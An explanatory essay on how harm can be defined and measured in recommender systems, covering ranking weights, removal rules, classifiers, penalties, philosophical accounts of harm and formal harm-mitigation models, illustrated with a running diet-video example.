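# Defining harm in recommender systems: contested values, measurement and the authority to decide

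## How a recommender ranks items and where a definition of harm enters

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a search query. Recommenders fill the main feeds of TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), and similar systems pick songs, news stories, products and job adverts. They select much of what billions of people see online. Critics have blamed them for harms ranging from political hostility to eating disorders, and both companies and governments have tried to reduce those harms. To do so, somebody has to turn the word "harm" into something specific, such as a list of banned items, a label, a number to subtract from an item's score or a figure to monitor, and people often disagree about what counts as harm.

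A user of a short-video app watches a clip about losing weight to the end. Over the next few days the app shows her more clips like it, and she watches most of those too. After a month, a large part of her feed is about diets, calorie counts and before-and-after pictures. She has never complained, and no single clip breaks the app's rules. Some people would say the app is harming her and others that it is giving her what she wants, and who is right depends partly on what the software does.

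### How a feed is built

Most large recommenders share a broad design, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes in simplified form. The system starts with a pool of items, which on a video app is everything people have posted except what the company's moderation has removed. The pool may hold billions of items, too many to examine closely while a user waits, so a fast, rough search first picks out a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit her. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which followed a post through the code that X published in 2025, reports about 1,700 candidates each time a user opens the main feed.

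A statistical model then predicts, for each candidate, how likely this user is to respond to it in various ways. Twitter's model in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of behaviour, among them replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). X's newer model makes about sixty predictions, by the count in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026.

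Engagement is the general name for recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and watch time. Stray and colleagues define it more carefully as behaviour in the normal course of use that designers take as a sign of value to the user, the platform or somebody else. Behaviour can therefore count as engagement even if the designers are wrong about its value.

The remaining ingredient is a set of weights. The system multiplies each predicted probability *p* by a weight *w*, which fixes how much that behaviour is worth, and adds up the results:

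S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

The sum S is the item's ranking score, and the feed shows items from the highest score to the lowest. The total weighted engagement over the feed is the objective function, the quantity engineers built the system to maximize.

Suppose three candidates are left for the user who has been watching weight-loss videos, and the company has set the weights at 2 for finishing a video, 1 for a like, 5 for a share and −10 for a tap on "not interested". These numbers are invented.

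| Video | Finishes | Likes | Shares | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day diet | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.50 |
| Comedy sketch | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| Cooking lesson | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.15 |

The diet video scores (2 × 0.70) + (1 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.04) − (10 × 0.02) = 1.50, so it goes first. If the platform halves the weight on finishing, from 2 to 1, and changes no other weight or prediction, the scores become 0.80 for the diet video, 0.90 for the sketch and 0.85 for the cooking lesson, and the diet video drops from first place to last. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rightly distinguish predicting a reaction, which is forecasting, from deciding what the reaction is worth, which is a judgment the platform makes.

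X's weight for a reply was 13.5 in 2023 and 5.0 in the version it published in August 2026, while a like counts for 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives a weight of −234 for a report to the moderators. These weights multiply predictions about a single viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so some readers of the code were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so the weight has to be large for a tiny probability to noticeably affect the score. A one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer will report a post takes 0.234 off its score, about as much as a 47 per cent chance of a like adds.

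The three-video example exaggerates the power of the weights. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and ran it in simulation on tweets about the 2024 US election. When they put in the August 2026 weights, the order of the tweets hardly changed. They also tried 2,083 other settings to reduce exposure to low-credibility sources, and about three quarters of those increased it. A company may therefore not be able to reduce a type of content by adjusting its existing settings.

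Recommenders also score each video on its own, so many make one more pass over the list to compare the items with each other, for instance to stop a single topic or author from filling the screen. This last pass could matter more than any score for the user with the weight-loss videos, because it could catch a run of forty diet videos, each of which would be ordinary by itself.

### Four points at which someone must say what harm is

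The calculation described so far includes no definition of harm. One can enter through a rule that removes items, the labels that train a classifier, a penalty in the objective function, or the metric a company tracks when it tests a new version.

A removal rule is the bluntest of these. The app might ban videos that urge people to fast for ten days and allow recipes for light lunches. Even a yes-or-no rule involves a view about whom a mistake would hurt. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X can show a post, put it behind a warning or hide it, and 26 of the checks apply only when the viewer does not follow the author. The reasoning appears to be that a filter strict enough to catch nearly all spam will also catch innocent posts, and that hiding those from someone who chose to follow the author is worse than failing to recommend them to a stranger. A removal rule cannot address any harm from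 a feed in which every video is allowed, like that of the user in the example.

Nobody can check every upload by hand, so companies train a classifier, a model that learns to sort items from labelled examples. Stray and colleagues describe the usual process as writing a question for human raters, collecting their answers and fitting a model that predicts them. The definition of harm then depends on the wording of the question and the raters' habits. "Does this video promote extreme dieting?" and "Could this video distress someone with an eating disorder?" would produce different classifiers from the same videos. Raters are also expensive and inconsistent, and the way they use a label can change over time.

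Outsiders often cannot find the definition. Bekavac and Mayer found filters in the 2025 code that, when X switches them on, remove posts that its language model Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violent. They did not find a definition of "spam" anywhere in the release, or of "slop" or "low quality", which are also among Grok's labels. Researchers also have to use proxies. Li and Gao labelled tweets by the credibility of the websites they linked to, partly because there is no agreed definition of misinformation for individual claims. This is reasonable for a simulation, but it misses false stories on respectable sites and counts true stories on disreputable sites as bad.

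A penalty leaves the video up and lowers its score. If a classifier marks the diet video as harmful and the company subtracts 0.2, the score falls from 1.50 to 1.30 and the video comes second. A penalty of 0.4 would put it last. The size of the penalty reflects how much engagement the company will give up for a given reduction in harm, which engineers formalize with a set of harmful items and a harm weight. X's −234 is also a penalty, but it defines harm by the viewer's own expected objections, so it would do little for someone who finishes every diet video and has no wish to report any.

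A penalty can be applied without directly measuring the harm it is meant to reduce. Li and Gao tested a rule that scaled down the whole score of any tweet that their model expected to draw few replies or quotations, on the theory that people share unreliable material quickly and discuss it less. The rule did not use the source's credibility, yet in the simulation it cut the share of exposure going to low-credibility tweets by about 8 per cent at its stricter settings. A comparable signal may not exist for weight-loss videos, because a long and lively comment thread under a diet video is not evidence that the diet is safe.

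A penalty also cannot replace the rest of the objective. Stray and colleagues wrote about values as well as harms because a designer who knows only what to avoid has no guidance on what to select. In the example, once the diet video has moved down, the comedy sketch ranks first because of its engagement.

Before releasing a new version to everyone, a company usually runs an A/B test, in which it gives the version to a small group of users and compares them with the rest. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) reports that in live tests on TikTok, a new source of candidates raised engagement with the "vertical" content it was meant to find by 4.1 per cent and engagement overall by about 0.01 per cent. Those figures would look the same if some of the increase had come from people watching more diet videos than was good for them. Teams can add a guardrail, a limit on how far some other measure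 may worsen, but somebody has to choose that measure beforehand. Stray and colleagues report that when one measure improves and another declines, the company negotiates the trade-off internally.

The definitions of harm at these four points can differ. A company could remove videos for what they depict, label them by what raters find distasteful, penalise those that viewers report, and test new versions of the recommender by how many people close their accounts. It could describe all of these as reducing harm.

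### Harmed compared with what, by whose standard, and measured how

Stray and colleagues count people who post, the company, and people who do not use the service as having a stake in a recommender, along with its users. A dietitian who gives sound advice loses an audience when a filter mistakes her videos for crash diets. X acknowledged the interests of people who post in August 2026, when it released a tool that shows people the labels on their own accounts and posts. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said it wanted them to be able to judge "whether the system is fair". Someone who has never opened the app can also be affected, as when a boy picks up ideas about food from his older sister, who uses it. The company running the service earns money from attention, so it has an interest in how harm is defined.

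To say that the feed harmed the user is to compare her with how she would have been otherwise, and that alternative can be defined in several ways. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a plain list of the newest tweets from the accounts that each of their 806 participants followed, and found that ranking increased the share of angry and partisan tweets. That baseline suited their purpose, but for someone who follows a dozen diet accounts, the plain list might contain more weight-loss videos than the ranked feed, and the recommender would seem to have protected her. The conclusion could easily reverse if the comparison were instead with how she would be after a month without the app, or with a feed that changed the subject after the third diet video.

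It is just as unclear what standard of harm to apply. The same viewing history could belong to a woman whose surgeon has told her to lose weight before an operation, or to a fourteen-year-old who has stopped eating lunch. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer that someone has an eating disorder may, or must, withhold dieting videos the person has plainly said they want, if research shows that such videos are bad for people with that disorder. They also point out that privacy is a reason not to infer illnesses at all, even when early help might do some good. Leaving the ranking alone does not avoid the question because, as *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) argues, a feed that runs on engagement already favours some values over others.

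The company can count finished diet videos the same day. Learning whether the user has begun to skip meals would take months and a questionnaire that she might not answer honestly. Stray and colleagues estimate that behavioural records outnumber survey answers and human labels by many orders of magnitude. They also find little consensus on how to define well-being, which is what most people would want the surveys to capture. Behavioural data is therefore always available, and it is tempting to use it in place of direct evidence about well-being.

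The first problem is therefore to specify harm by stating which baseline, standard and measure the software should use in a case like this one. There may be no single right answer, and the answer may change as the feed changes what the user wants.

Even a precise definition of harm would leave open who has the standing to choose it. Product teams typically choose the metrics now, and Stray and colleagues observe that whoever defines a metric has considerable influence over what the recommender does. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public health and to minors, and, as Bekavac and Mayer note, it names recommender design as a factor in those risks. The European Commission has examined TikTok under that law. But a duty to reduce a risk does not settle whether users, doctors, companies or officials should define that risk.

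The third problem is connecting the social account of harm to the technical one. A psychologist who studies disordered eating follows a person over months and considers her family, school and earlier health, while a ranking model scores one video for one user in a fraction of a second. For the psychologist's finding to change that score, someone has to translate it into a label, a penalty or a test, and someone who understands the finding has to check that the translation preserves its meaning.

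## What it means to be harmed by a feed

Articles about algorithmic harm rarely define harm. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) points out that those that do usually borrow from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined harm as a setback to a person's interests. Feinberg's *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977) explains that a person has an interest in something when she stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out.

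Some of these interests are in things people need whatever their goals, such as health and enough money. Feinberg calls these welfare interests, and a person can have them even in things she doesn't want. Others, which he calls ulterior interests, come from long-range aims like writing a book or raising a family, and a person has them only because she wants those things. The user who keeps watching weight-loss videos has a welfare interest in her health and might have an ulterior interest in qualifying as a nurse. The feed could set back the first if it leads her to skip meals, and the second if it takes up evenings she meant to spend studying.

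Wanting something does not by itself give a person an interest, or stake, in it. Feinberg's example is a passing desire to go to the cinema. A want creates an interest only if it is fairly deep and stable, and aimed at something the person can reasonably hope for and help to bring about. If an app withholds a diet video that a user would have enjoyed, she may be disappointed, but the app has not harmed her. Most of what a recommender records, such as taps and finished videos, is evidence of passing desires.

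### Wrongs, hurts, risks and missed benefits

A wrong is unjust treatment, and it can occur without harm. Suppose the app shows job adverts and hides one for a well-paid engineering post from all women. The user, a woman set on nursing, would have scrolled past it. She is no worse off, but the app has discriminated against her. Diberardino and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a biased hiring algorithm rejects someone who would have turned the job down.

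People can also be harmed without being wronged. Suppose the app limits how many videos on one topic it shows in a row, for good reasons and with fair notice. As a result, a dietitian who posts careful advice loses a third of her audience and part of her income. The change has set back her interests but was not unjust to her, much as a justified redundancy harms an employee without wronging them.

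Some definitions of harm require both a setback to someone's interests and a wrong. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025), a study of the harms of forecasting, provisionally defines harm as setting back an interest unjustly or wrongly. Feinberg's legal definition also required fault and the violation of a right. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry, 2003) objects that someone who damages another person's interests has harmed them whether or not anyone is to blame. Perry's usage is more practical for recommenders. If harm required a wrong, a company that had taken reasonable care could report that it had harmed nobody, even if its feed had made thousands of users ill. Perry's usage also makes harm easier to measure, because an experiment can detect illness but can't determine whether it was caused unjustly.

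Diberardino and colleagues distinguish wrongs from harms because a wrong creates stronger duties, sometimes including a duty to make amends. They advise designers to avoid wrongful harms first and then any systematic harms they can foresee. They also say nobody should build a system they can reasonably expect to wrong someone. That seems too strict for a service with a billion users, since its designers can always expect it to treat somebody unjustly.

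Feinberg also distinguished harms from hurts and offences, which are unpleasant but do not impede any interest. A before-and-after picture might make the user miserable for ten minutes. According to Diberardino and colleagues, whether an offence amounts to more than that depends partly on how long it lasts, whether the person can escape it and whether she went looking for it. These criteria are hard to apply to a feed. Ten minutes of misery every night for a year could cause her to lose sleep and friends. She can close the app, but the pictures will be there when she opens it again, and in a sense she asked for them by watching. X's heavy penalty on posts that a viewer is likely to report probably catches offence better than harm, because people report what upsets them.

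A drunk driver who gets home safely has put people at risk without injuring anyone. Scholars disagree about whether imposing a risk is itself a harm, and Rostami-Tabar and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable for simplicity. The distinction is useful for recommenders. When the system ranks a diet video, nobody knows how it will affect a particular viewer, so engineers can only act on a risk. If a year later a few viewers have become ill and most have not, it would be an exaggeration to say that the app harmed them all.

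Harming people is hard to distinguish from failing to benefit them. Hanna's *Harm* (2016) discusses a case by the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have loved them, but then keeps them. Few people would say that Batman harmed Robin. Similarly, an app that shows a user comedy when it could have taught her some anatomy has only failed to benefit her. But if she had paid for anatomy lessons, the comedy would look more like a harm, so the distinction depends on what she could expect.

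### The choice of baseline

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off had it not happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition. The baseline is the alternative situation with which we compare her actual one.

Suppose a perfect measure puts a user's well-being at 6 out of 10 with the personalised feed, and she would be at 7 with a chronological feed and 5 without the app. The personalised feed has harmed her compared with the chronological one but benefited her compared with having no app. Both claims are true, and more data about her would not refute either, so the company could cite one and its critics the other without anybody getting a fact wrong.

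Which comparison is relevant depends on the decision. A parent thinking of deleting the app should compare the user's 6 with the app to her 5 without it. An engineer choosing between two ranking systems should compare her 6 under one to her 7 under the other, the kind of comparison that Milli and colleagues made for Twitter. "Without the app" can mean that only she lacks it or that nobody has it. She might be at 5 if she alone lacks it, because all her friends make their plans there. If nobody had it, her friends would make their plans somewhere else and she might be at 8. A government considering a ban for everyone her age should therefore compare 6 to 8 rather than to 5.

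Perry prefers a historical baseline, on which an event harms someone if it causes her to be worse off than she was before. This test works well for injuries such as a broken leg. In one well-known case, a careless taxi driver injures a passenger, who then misses a flight that crashes and kills everyone on board. The passenger is better off than if the driver had been careful, but intuitively the driver still harmed him. The historical test works less well when somebody prevents an improvement. Feinberg imagined a kidnapper who keeps a contestant from a pageant in which she would have won a million dollars. She is no worse off than she was the day before, so the kidnapping doesn't count as harm on this test. The test could also miss the harm from a feed that holds back a teenager's development, because at fifteen she may be better off than she was at thirteen but still much worse off than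 she would have been without the feed.

Another option is to compare her with how well off she ought to be. In *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, Tahzib quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz's claim that "one can harm another by denying him what is due to him". This explains why a doctor on duty who does not treat a sick man harms him, while a passing stranger only fails to help him. If the company owes a fourteen-year-old a feed that changes the subject after a few diet videos, it harms her by not providing one, even if she is better off than she would be without the app. The drawback is that we must first decide what the company owes her, so the definition of harm again depends on what counts as a wrong.

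A single score can also hide a harm. The user's one-point gain over having no app might combine a two-point gain in company with a one-point loss in health. Philosophers therefore also speak of harm in some respect, which *What it means for an event to harm* describes as being worse off in that respect than one would otherwise have been. Perry doubts that a person's interests add up to one overall interest. For a team deciding what to fix, the loss in health is more useful to know than the total.

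### A formula for harm

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a formula. They compare what the system did, *a*, with a default action, *ā*, which the analyst has to choose. Let *x* be the circumstances, *y* what actually happened to the person, and *U* how good an outcome is for her. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome *y** that the default action might have produced. P is the probability that it would have produced *y**, given what in fact happened. The "max" means that only the cases in which she would have done better count as harm. The cases in which she would have done worse go into a matching formula for benefit.

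If the default is the chronological feed, the user's harm is 7 − 6 = 1. If the default is no app, it is 0, because 5 − 6 is negative. More recent work on AI uses the same structure. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, from 2025, defines harm as the expected gain in utility if a system had made a default decision instead. (The paper's name in full is *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025).)

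Richens and colleagues use a medical example to explain why they wanted such a formula. Half of the people with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The survival rates are the same, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, since half of the people treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it.

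Richens and colleagues also prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected well-being between the action and the default. An ordinary A/B test measures only that difference. Suppose a new version of the feed raises the well-being of 90 users by 1 point each and lowers that of 10 others by 9 points each. Averaged over all 100 users, the benefit and the harm are both 0.9 points, so the mean effect is zero. A team that looked only at the mean would conclude that the new version made no difference.

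Average harm also doesn't show whether a few people were harmed badly or many were harmed slightly. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the harm rate, the share of people harmed, from the harm value, the expected loss. In the example, the harm rate is 10 per cent. If the feed had instead lowered 90 people by 1 point and raised 10 people by 9, the mean effect and average harm would be the same, but the harm rate would be 90 per cent. Those 90 people would be only slightly annoyed, whereas the ten people harmed in the original example may have become seriously ill.

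No test can observe the same user under both versions of the feed at once. Suppose half of the users score 3 and half score 7 under the old feed, and the same is true under the new one. Perhaps no user's score changed, or perhaps every 3 became a 7 and every 7 became a 3, in which case half of the users lost 4 points and the average harm is 2. The test results would be identical in both cases. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) explains that a randomised trial can therefore usually give only upper and lower bounds on the share of people harmed.

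They also show that ranking options by the number of people harmed can produce a circle. In their invented example, doctors can leave tuberculosis untreated, give strong antibiotics or give weak ones, and outcomes are ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects). Without treatment, one sixth of patients end at 1 and five sixths at 4. With strong antibiotics, half end at 2 and half at 5. With weak ones, five sixths end at 3 and one sixth at 6. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak than on strong. But at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. A product team that compares each version of a feed only with the previous one could similarly approve two changes in a row that together leave most users worse off.

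Sawant and Stensrud would instead call an option harmful when it lowers expected utility. All three treatments average 3.5 on their scale, so the circle disappears. The harm to the ten users in the earlier example also disappears, unless the scale gives extra weight to very bad outcomes. Even that scale would not distinguish people whom the feed made ill from people who would have been ill anyway, and that distinction was the reason for preferring treatment 1.

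### A default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to measuring harm against a default action. Under the formula above, anyone who takes the default action causes no harm by definition. If the default for a doctor is to follow the clinical guidelines, then a doctor who follows them and causes a terrible allergic reaction has not harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that "no treatment" is the better default for that question. The objection still matters for recommenders, because a company might propose standard industry practice as the default, and then no standard feed would count as harmful.

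Beckers and colleagues instead compare a person's outcome with a default level of utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. An action harms her if her outcome is below the default and if taking that action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have left her even worse off.

On this scale the user is at 0.6 with the personalised feed, 0.7 with the chronological one and 0.5 without the app. If the default is 0.65, the personalised feed has harmed her, because she is below the default and the chronological feed would have been better. If the default is 0.55, she is above it, and the company has only failed to benefit her. This handles the golf clubs example, since Robin had no reason to expect any. It also explains why a waiter who gets no tip has a complaint in the United States but not in much of Europe.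 But somebody has to set the default, and Beckers and colleagues give no general method for doing so and say that reasonable people can disagree about it.

People can also disagree about which alternatives to include. In an example from the same paper, a self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid a stationary car, and its passenger, Bob, suffers a minor injury. If the only options were hitting the fence or hitting the car, as the manufacturer assumes, the harm was not strict. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered around the obstacle, which would make the harm strict. Similarly, a company might compare its feed only with having no app, while a critic might compare it with a version that limits diet videos.

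Richens and colleagues object with a case in which Alice steals money from Bob and a colleague then gives him the same amount. If the default is what Bob had before the theft, he has returned to it, so the theft did not harm him. Similarly, a user whose parents pay for a good therapist might return to the default level, and the feed's part in her illness would then not count as harm.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

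Klocksiem discusses pre-emption in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) as one of five standard objections to the counterfactual account. Suppose that if this app had not filled the user's evenings with diet videos, a rival app would have done so. She would have become just as ill, so on the simple counterfactual account this app has not harmed her, which is hard to believe. Beckers and colleagues use Bradley's example of Batman, who dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. The heart attack surely harmed him, even though the cannonball would have killed him anyway.

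They solve this by holding some of the actual facts fixed. The rival app did not show her the videos. With that fact fixed, she stays well if this app's videos are removed, so this app caused her illness. Richens and colleagues get the same result by leaving out the causal path through which this app's behaviour affects the rival's.

The analyst has to decide what to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who takes one dollar from Bob, and so prevents a worse thief from taking two, with a bystander who shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, and many would say that the bystander did not. Richens and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of harm, direct and total. Beckers and colleagues object, with some justification, that analysts who can freely choose causal paths can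 tailor the result.

For a recommender, the purpose of the inquiry can guide whether to let a rival app respond or hold it fixed. A health official who wants to know whether a new rule would reduce eating disorders should let the rival respond, because users who move to it will be no healthier. Someone who wants to know whether a particular app made a particular girl ill should hold the rival fixed. The argument that users would have seen the same content elsewhere is therefore relevant to the official's question, but it does little to excuse the app in the girl's case.

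### Interests shaped by bad circumstances

People sometimes adjust their wants to a bad situation. After a year of diet videos, the user might no longer want to eat with her friends or become a nurse, and might sincerely say she is content. Diberardino and colleagues mention such adaptive preferences as a difficulty for Feinberg's account, because a person may not feel that her interests have been set back even when it is obvious to others.

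Feinberg's account covers part of this. Her health is a welfare interest, so damage to it is a harm whatever she says. Her interest in nursing existed only because she wanted to be a nurse, and on Feinberg's view it would disappear if she stopped wanting that. Feinberg also accepted, more surprisingly, that making a child a worse person does not directly harm the child, provided that she can still pursue her own interests effectively. On this view, a feed that made a fourteen-year-old vain and unkind would not have harmed her for that reason alone.

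The formal versions still have this problem because each needs a utility function. Richens and colleagues use the person's own preferences, so the measured harm shrinks if those preferences have adapted. Beckers and colleagues allow other people's standards, and suggest one might use the parent's view to decide whether refusing a child ice cream is harmful. That would help with the fourteen-year-old, but another person's standards are much harder to justify for an adult who says she likes being thin.

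Harm can also be defined without comparing the user's condition to a baseline. On the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's non-comparative account, as Richens and colleagues report it, one harms people by causing them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. An eating disorder is a disease, so a feed that causes one does harm, regardless of what the user wants or which baseline anyone prefers. This account is attractive for the worst cases and is close to how a doctor might think.

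Defining harm as causing someone to be in a bad state works poorly for people who are doing well. If someone steals half of a lottery winner's money, the winner has been harmed but is still rich, which is not a bad state. The definition also needs a threshold for how bad a state must be, and there may be no sharp point at which worrying about food becomes an illness. It doesn't fully avoid comparison either, because showing that a feed caused an eating disorder usually requires saying what would have happened without the feed. Some minor things would also count as harms, such as the discomfort of a user whose legs are sore after following an exercise video.

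### What a list of harms leaves open

Companies often work from lists of harms instead of definitions. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) assembled one of the most thorough lists in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, sorting the harms described in 172 sources into five types. They found 85 articles in a database of computing research and another 125 sources by following citations and searching elsewhere, then dropped 38. The examples in the right-hand column below are invented.

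| Type of harm | What it covers | Example on the video app |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Unjust beliefs about social groups | A search for "healthy body" returns only thin white women |
| Allocative | Unequal access to resources and opportunities | Adverts for well-paid jobs go mostly to men |
| Quality of service | Worse performance for some groups | Automatic captions garble a dietitian's regional accent |
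| Interpersonal | Damage to relationships, agency, health or privacy | The user copies the diets and becomes ill |
| Social system | Damage to politics, culture, knowledge, the economy or the environment | False diet advice crowds out sound advice |

A list like this helps a team notice harms it might not have considered. The diet videos clearly belong under "diminished health and well-being", one of the interpersonal subtypes. Shelby and colleagues also cite research on feeds that encourage harmful identities, including ones built around disordered eating, which they place under loss of agency. Such overlaps are common, with about 80 per cent of the sources describing more than one type of harm.

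But the list has no baseline. "Opportunity loss" and "service or benefit loss" are subtypes, and neither means much until somebody says which opportunities and benefits people should have had. It sets no threshold for how ill or unhappy a user must be to count as harmed, and no rule for weighing one type of harm against another. Several types also include injustice in their definitions, so they mix harms with wrongs. The dietitian who loses income after a fair change to the ranking has suffered an economic loss, but Shelby and colleagues describe allocative harms as falling on historically marginalised groups, and she may not belong to one.

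Shelby and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied mainly on academic research, much of it with a Western outlook, and they warn that a fixed list of harms can distract people from those not on it.

### Values instead of harms

People asked Stray and colleagues why they had written about values rather than harms. They grant that the difference is sometimes only one of wording, since a recommender does harm when it fails to act in line with people's values. But they think a list of harms is too narrow. Doctors have an ethical duty to do good as well as to avoid harm, and most of the values Stray and colleagues discuss cover both. Well-being, for instance, is a reason not to make the user ill and also a reason to show her a cooking class she would love.

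The best reply is that we have stronger reason to prevent harm than to promote good. Most people think it is worse to make someone ill than to fail to cheer her up, and they would let the law forbid only the first. Three philosophers, including Shaw and Tanyi, start from the principle that harm to others is a reason, though not a conclusive one, for legal or social coercion. They argue that we must therefore limit what counts as harm if people are to stay free. If every shortfall in every value were a harm, a regulator could fine a company because its app was dull. Talk of values also makes it easier to trade some people's interests for others'. In the earlier example, a company could add up the small gains of ninety users and decide that they outweighed ten serious losses.

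That reply is right about the ten users, but it needs a firm distinction between harming people and failing to benefit them, and that distinction depends on the baseline. The user at 6 was harmed if she should have had the chronological feed, but at most missed a benefit if the alternative was no app. Carlson goes further in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, arguing that the counterfactual account is incompatible with the moral importance people attach to harm and benefit. If so, anyone who wants to give harm priority cannot rely on that account alone to define harm.

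Stray and colleagues are right that a ranking system needs some positive aim, and values can supply one. But it also needs a narrower definition of harm, with a stated baseline, to limit what it may do to anyone in pursuit of that aim. The choice of baseline makes little difference in the worst cases. A fourteen-year-old who ends up in hospital after copying the diets in her feed is worse off than she would have been with a chronological feed, a limit on diet videos or no app at all. The choice matters most for the far larger number of users who are at 6.

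## How engineers write harm into a recommender

Engineers can't program a feed to avoid leaving people worse off than they would otherwise have been, because logs don't record that alternative. In much technical work on harm, engineers instead start with a list of harmful items and try to make people choose them less often. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of this approach. Three of its six authors worked at Meta, which owns Instagram.

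### A harmful set and a harm weight

Chee and colleagues' model starts with every item a person could choose, on the app or anywhere else online. Some of these items form the harmful set, H, which somebody has fixed in advance. The researchers assume that the app's filters work perfectly, so it never recommends anything in H. A user can reach a harmful item only by ignoring the feed and finding it herself.

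Each item has a score, a positive number for how much this user likes it. Add up the scores of the items in the feed and call the total s(feed). The chance that she clicks on one of them is

p(click) = s(feed) / (s(feed) + c)

where c is a constant that sets how easily she ignores the feed. If she does ignore it, she picks from all the items there are, and is likelier to pick those with higher scores. The chance that she ends up with a harmful one is

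p(harm) = (1 − p(click)) × s(H) / s(all)

where s(H) is the total score of the harmful items and s(all) the total score of everything. The system then looks for the feed that maximises

p(click) − λ × p(harm)

where λ is the harm weight, or how many clicks the company would give up to avoid one harmful choice.

Suppose the feed's total score is 6 and c is 4. Then p(click) is 6/10, or 0.6. If H holds 10 per cent of all score, p(harm) is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and with λ at 5 the objective is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If a stricter reviewer then adds more items to H, raising its share to 20 per cent, reported harm doubles to 0.08 and the objective falls to 0.2, although the user's behaviour has not changed.

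The best feed also stays the same. A less appealing feed with a score of 4 would get p(click) down to 0.5 and p(harm) up to 0.05 on the short list or 0.10 on the long one, so it is worse on both counts. Writing h for H's share of all score, the objective rearranges to

p(click) × (1 + λh) − λh

If her preferences are fixed, the app's recommendations can't change h or λ, so the app can raise the total only by raising p(click). Chee and colleagues prove from this that showing the most clickable items is optimal for every value of λ, so a recommender with λ set at 1,000 would show the same feed as one with λ at zero.

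The reasoning behind the theorem is that a user who clicks on the feed has not left it for something worse. Suppose H contains websites that teach people to starve themselves, and the app's diet videos are all allowed. The user in the running example likes diet videos, so the model recommends them and treats each one she watches as protection against the websites.

### When recommendations move preferences

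The theorem fails once watching a video changes what the user wants to watch next. To model this, Chee and colleagues describe each user by a list of numbers, u, and each item by another, v. An item's score is e^(u·v), which is large when the two lists point in the same direction. On average, each choice then moves her tastes a little:

new u = βu₀ + αv + (1 − α − β)u

Here u₀ is the taste she started with, β is how strongly she returns to it, and α is how strongly the item she chose attracts her. Under certain conditions her tastes eventually settle, and the model measures clicks and harm at that point.

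H's share of all score now depends on the feed, so λ can matter. In an invented example, a diet feed keeps p(click) at 0.60 but eventually raises H's share from 10 to 30 per cent, because the websites resemble the videos. A cooking feed has a p(click) of 0.58 and lowers H's share to 5 per cent. Then p(harm) is 0.12 for the diet feed and 0.021 for the cooking feed. The diet feed wins if λ is zero, but the cooking feed wins if λ is above about 0.2.

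An engineer might look for the best feed by optimizing for a user's present tastes, seeing where those tastes settle, and repeating. But each round treats the user's tastes as fixed, so it picks the most clickable feed and λ drops out again. Chee and colleagues prove that this shortcut can fall short of the best feed by any amount. In their proof, two safe items are almost equally appealing, and the shortcut picks the slightly more appealing one even though it resembles a harmful item. Their own method calculates how a small change in the feed would shift the settled tastes, and adjusts the feed accordingly.

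Whether any change to a person's tastes is objectionable is a separate question. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) studies an objective that rewards a feed for keeping preferences close to where they began, which doesn't require defining a harmful set.

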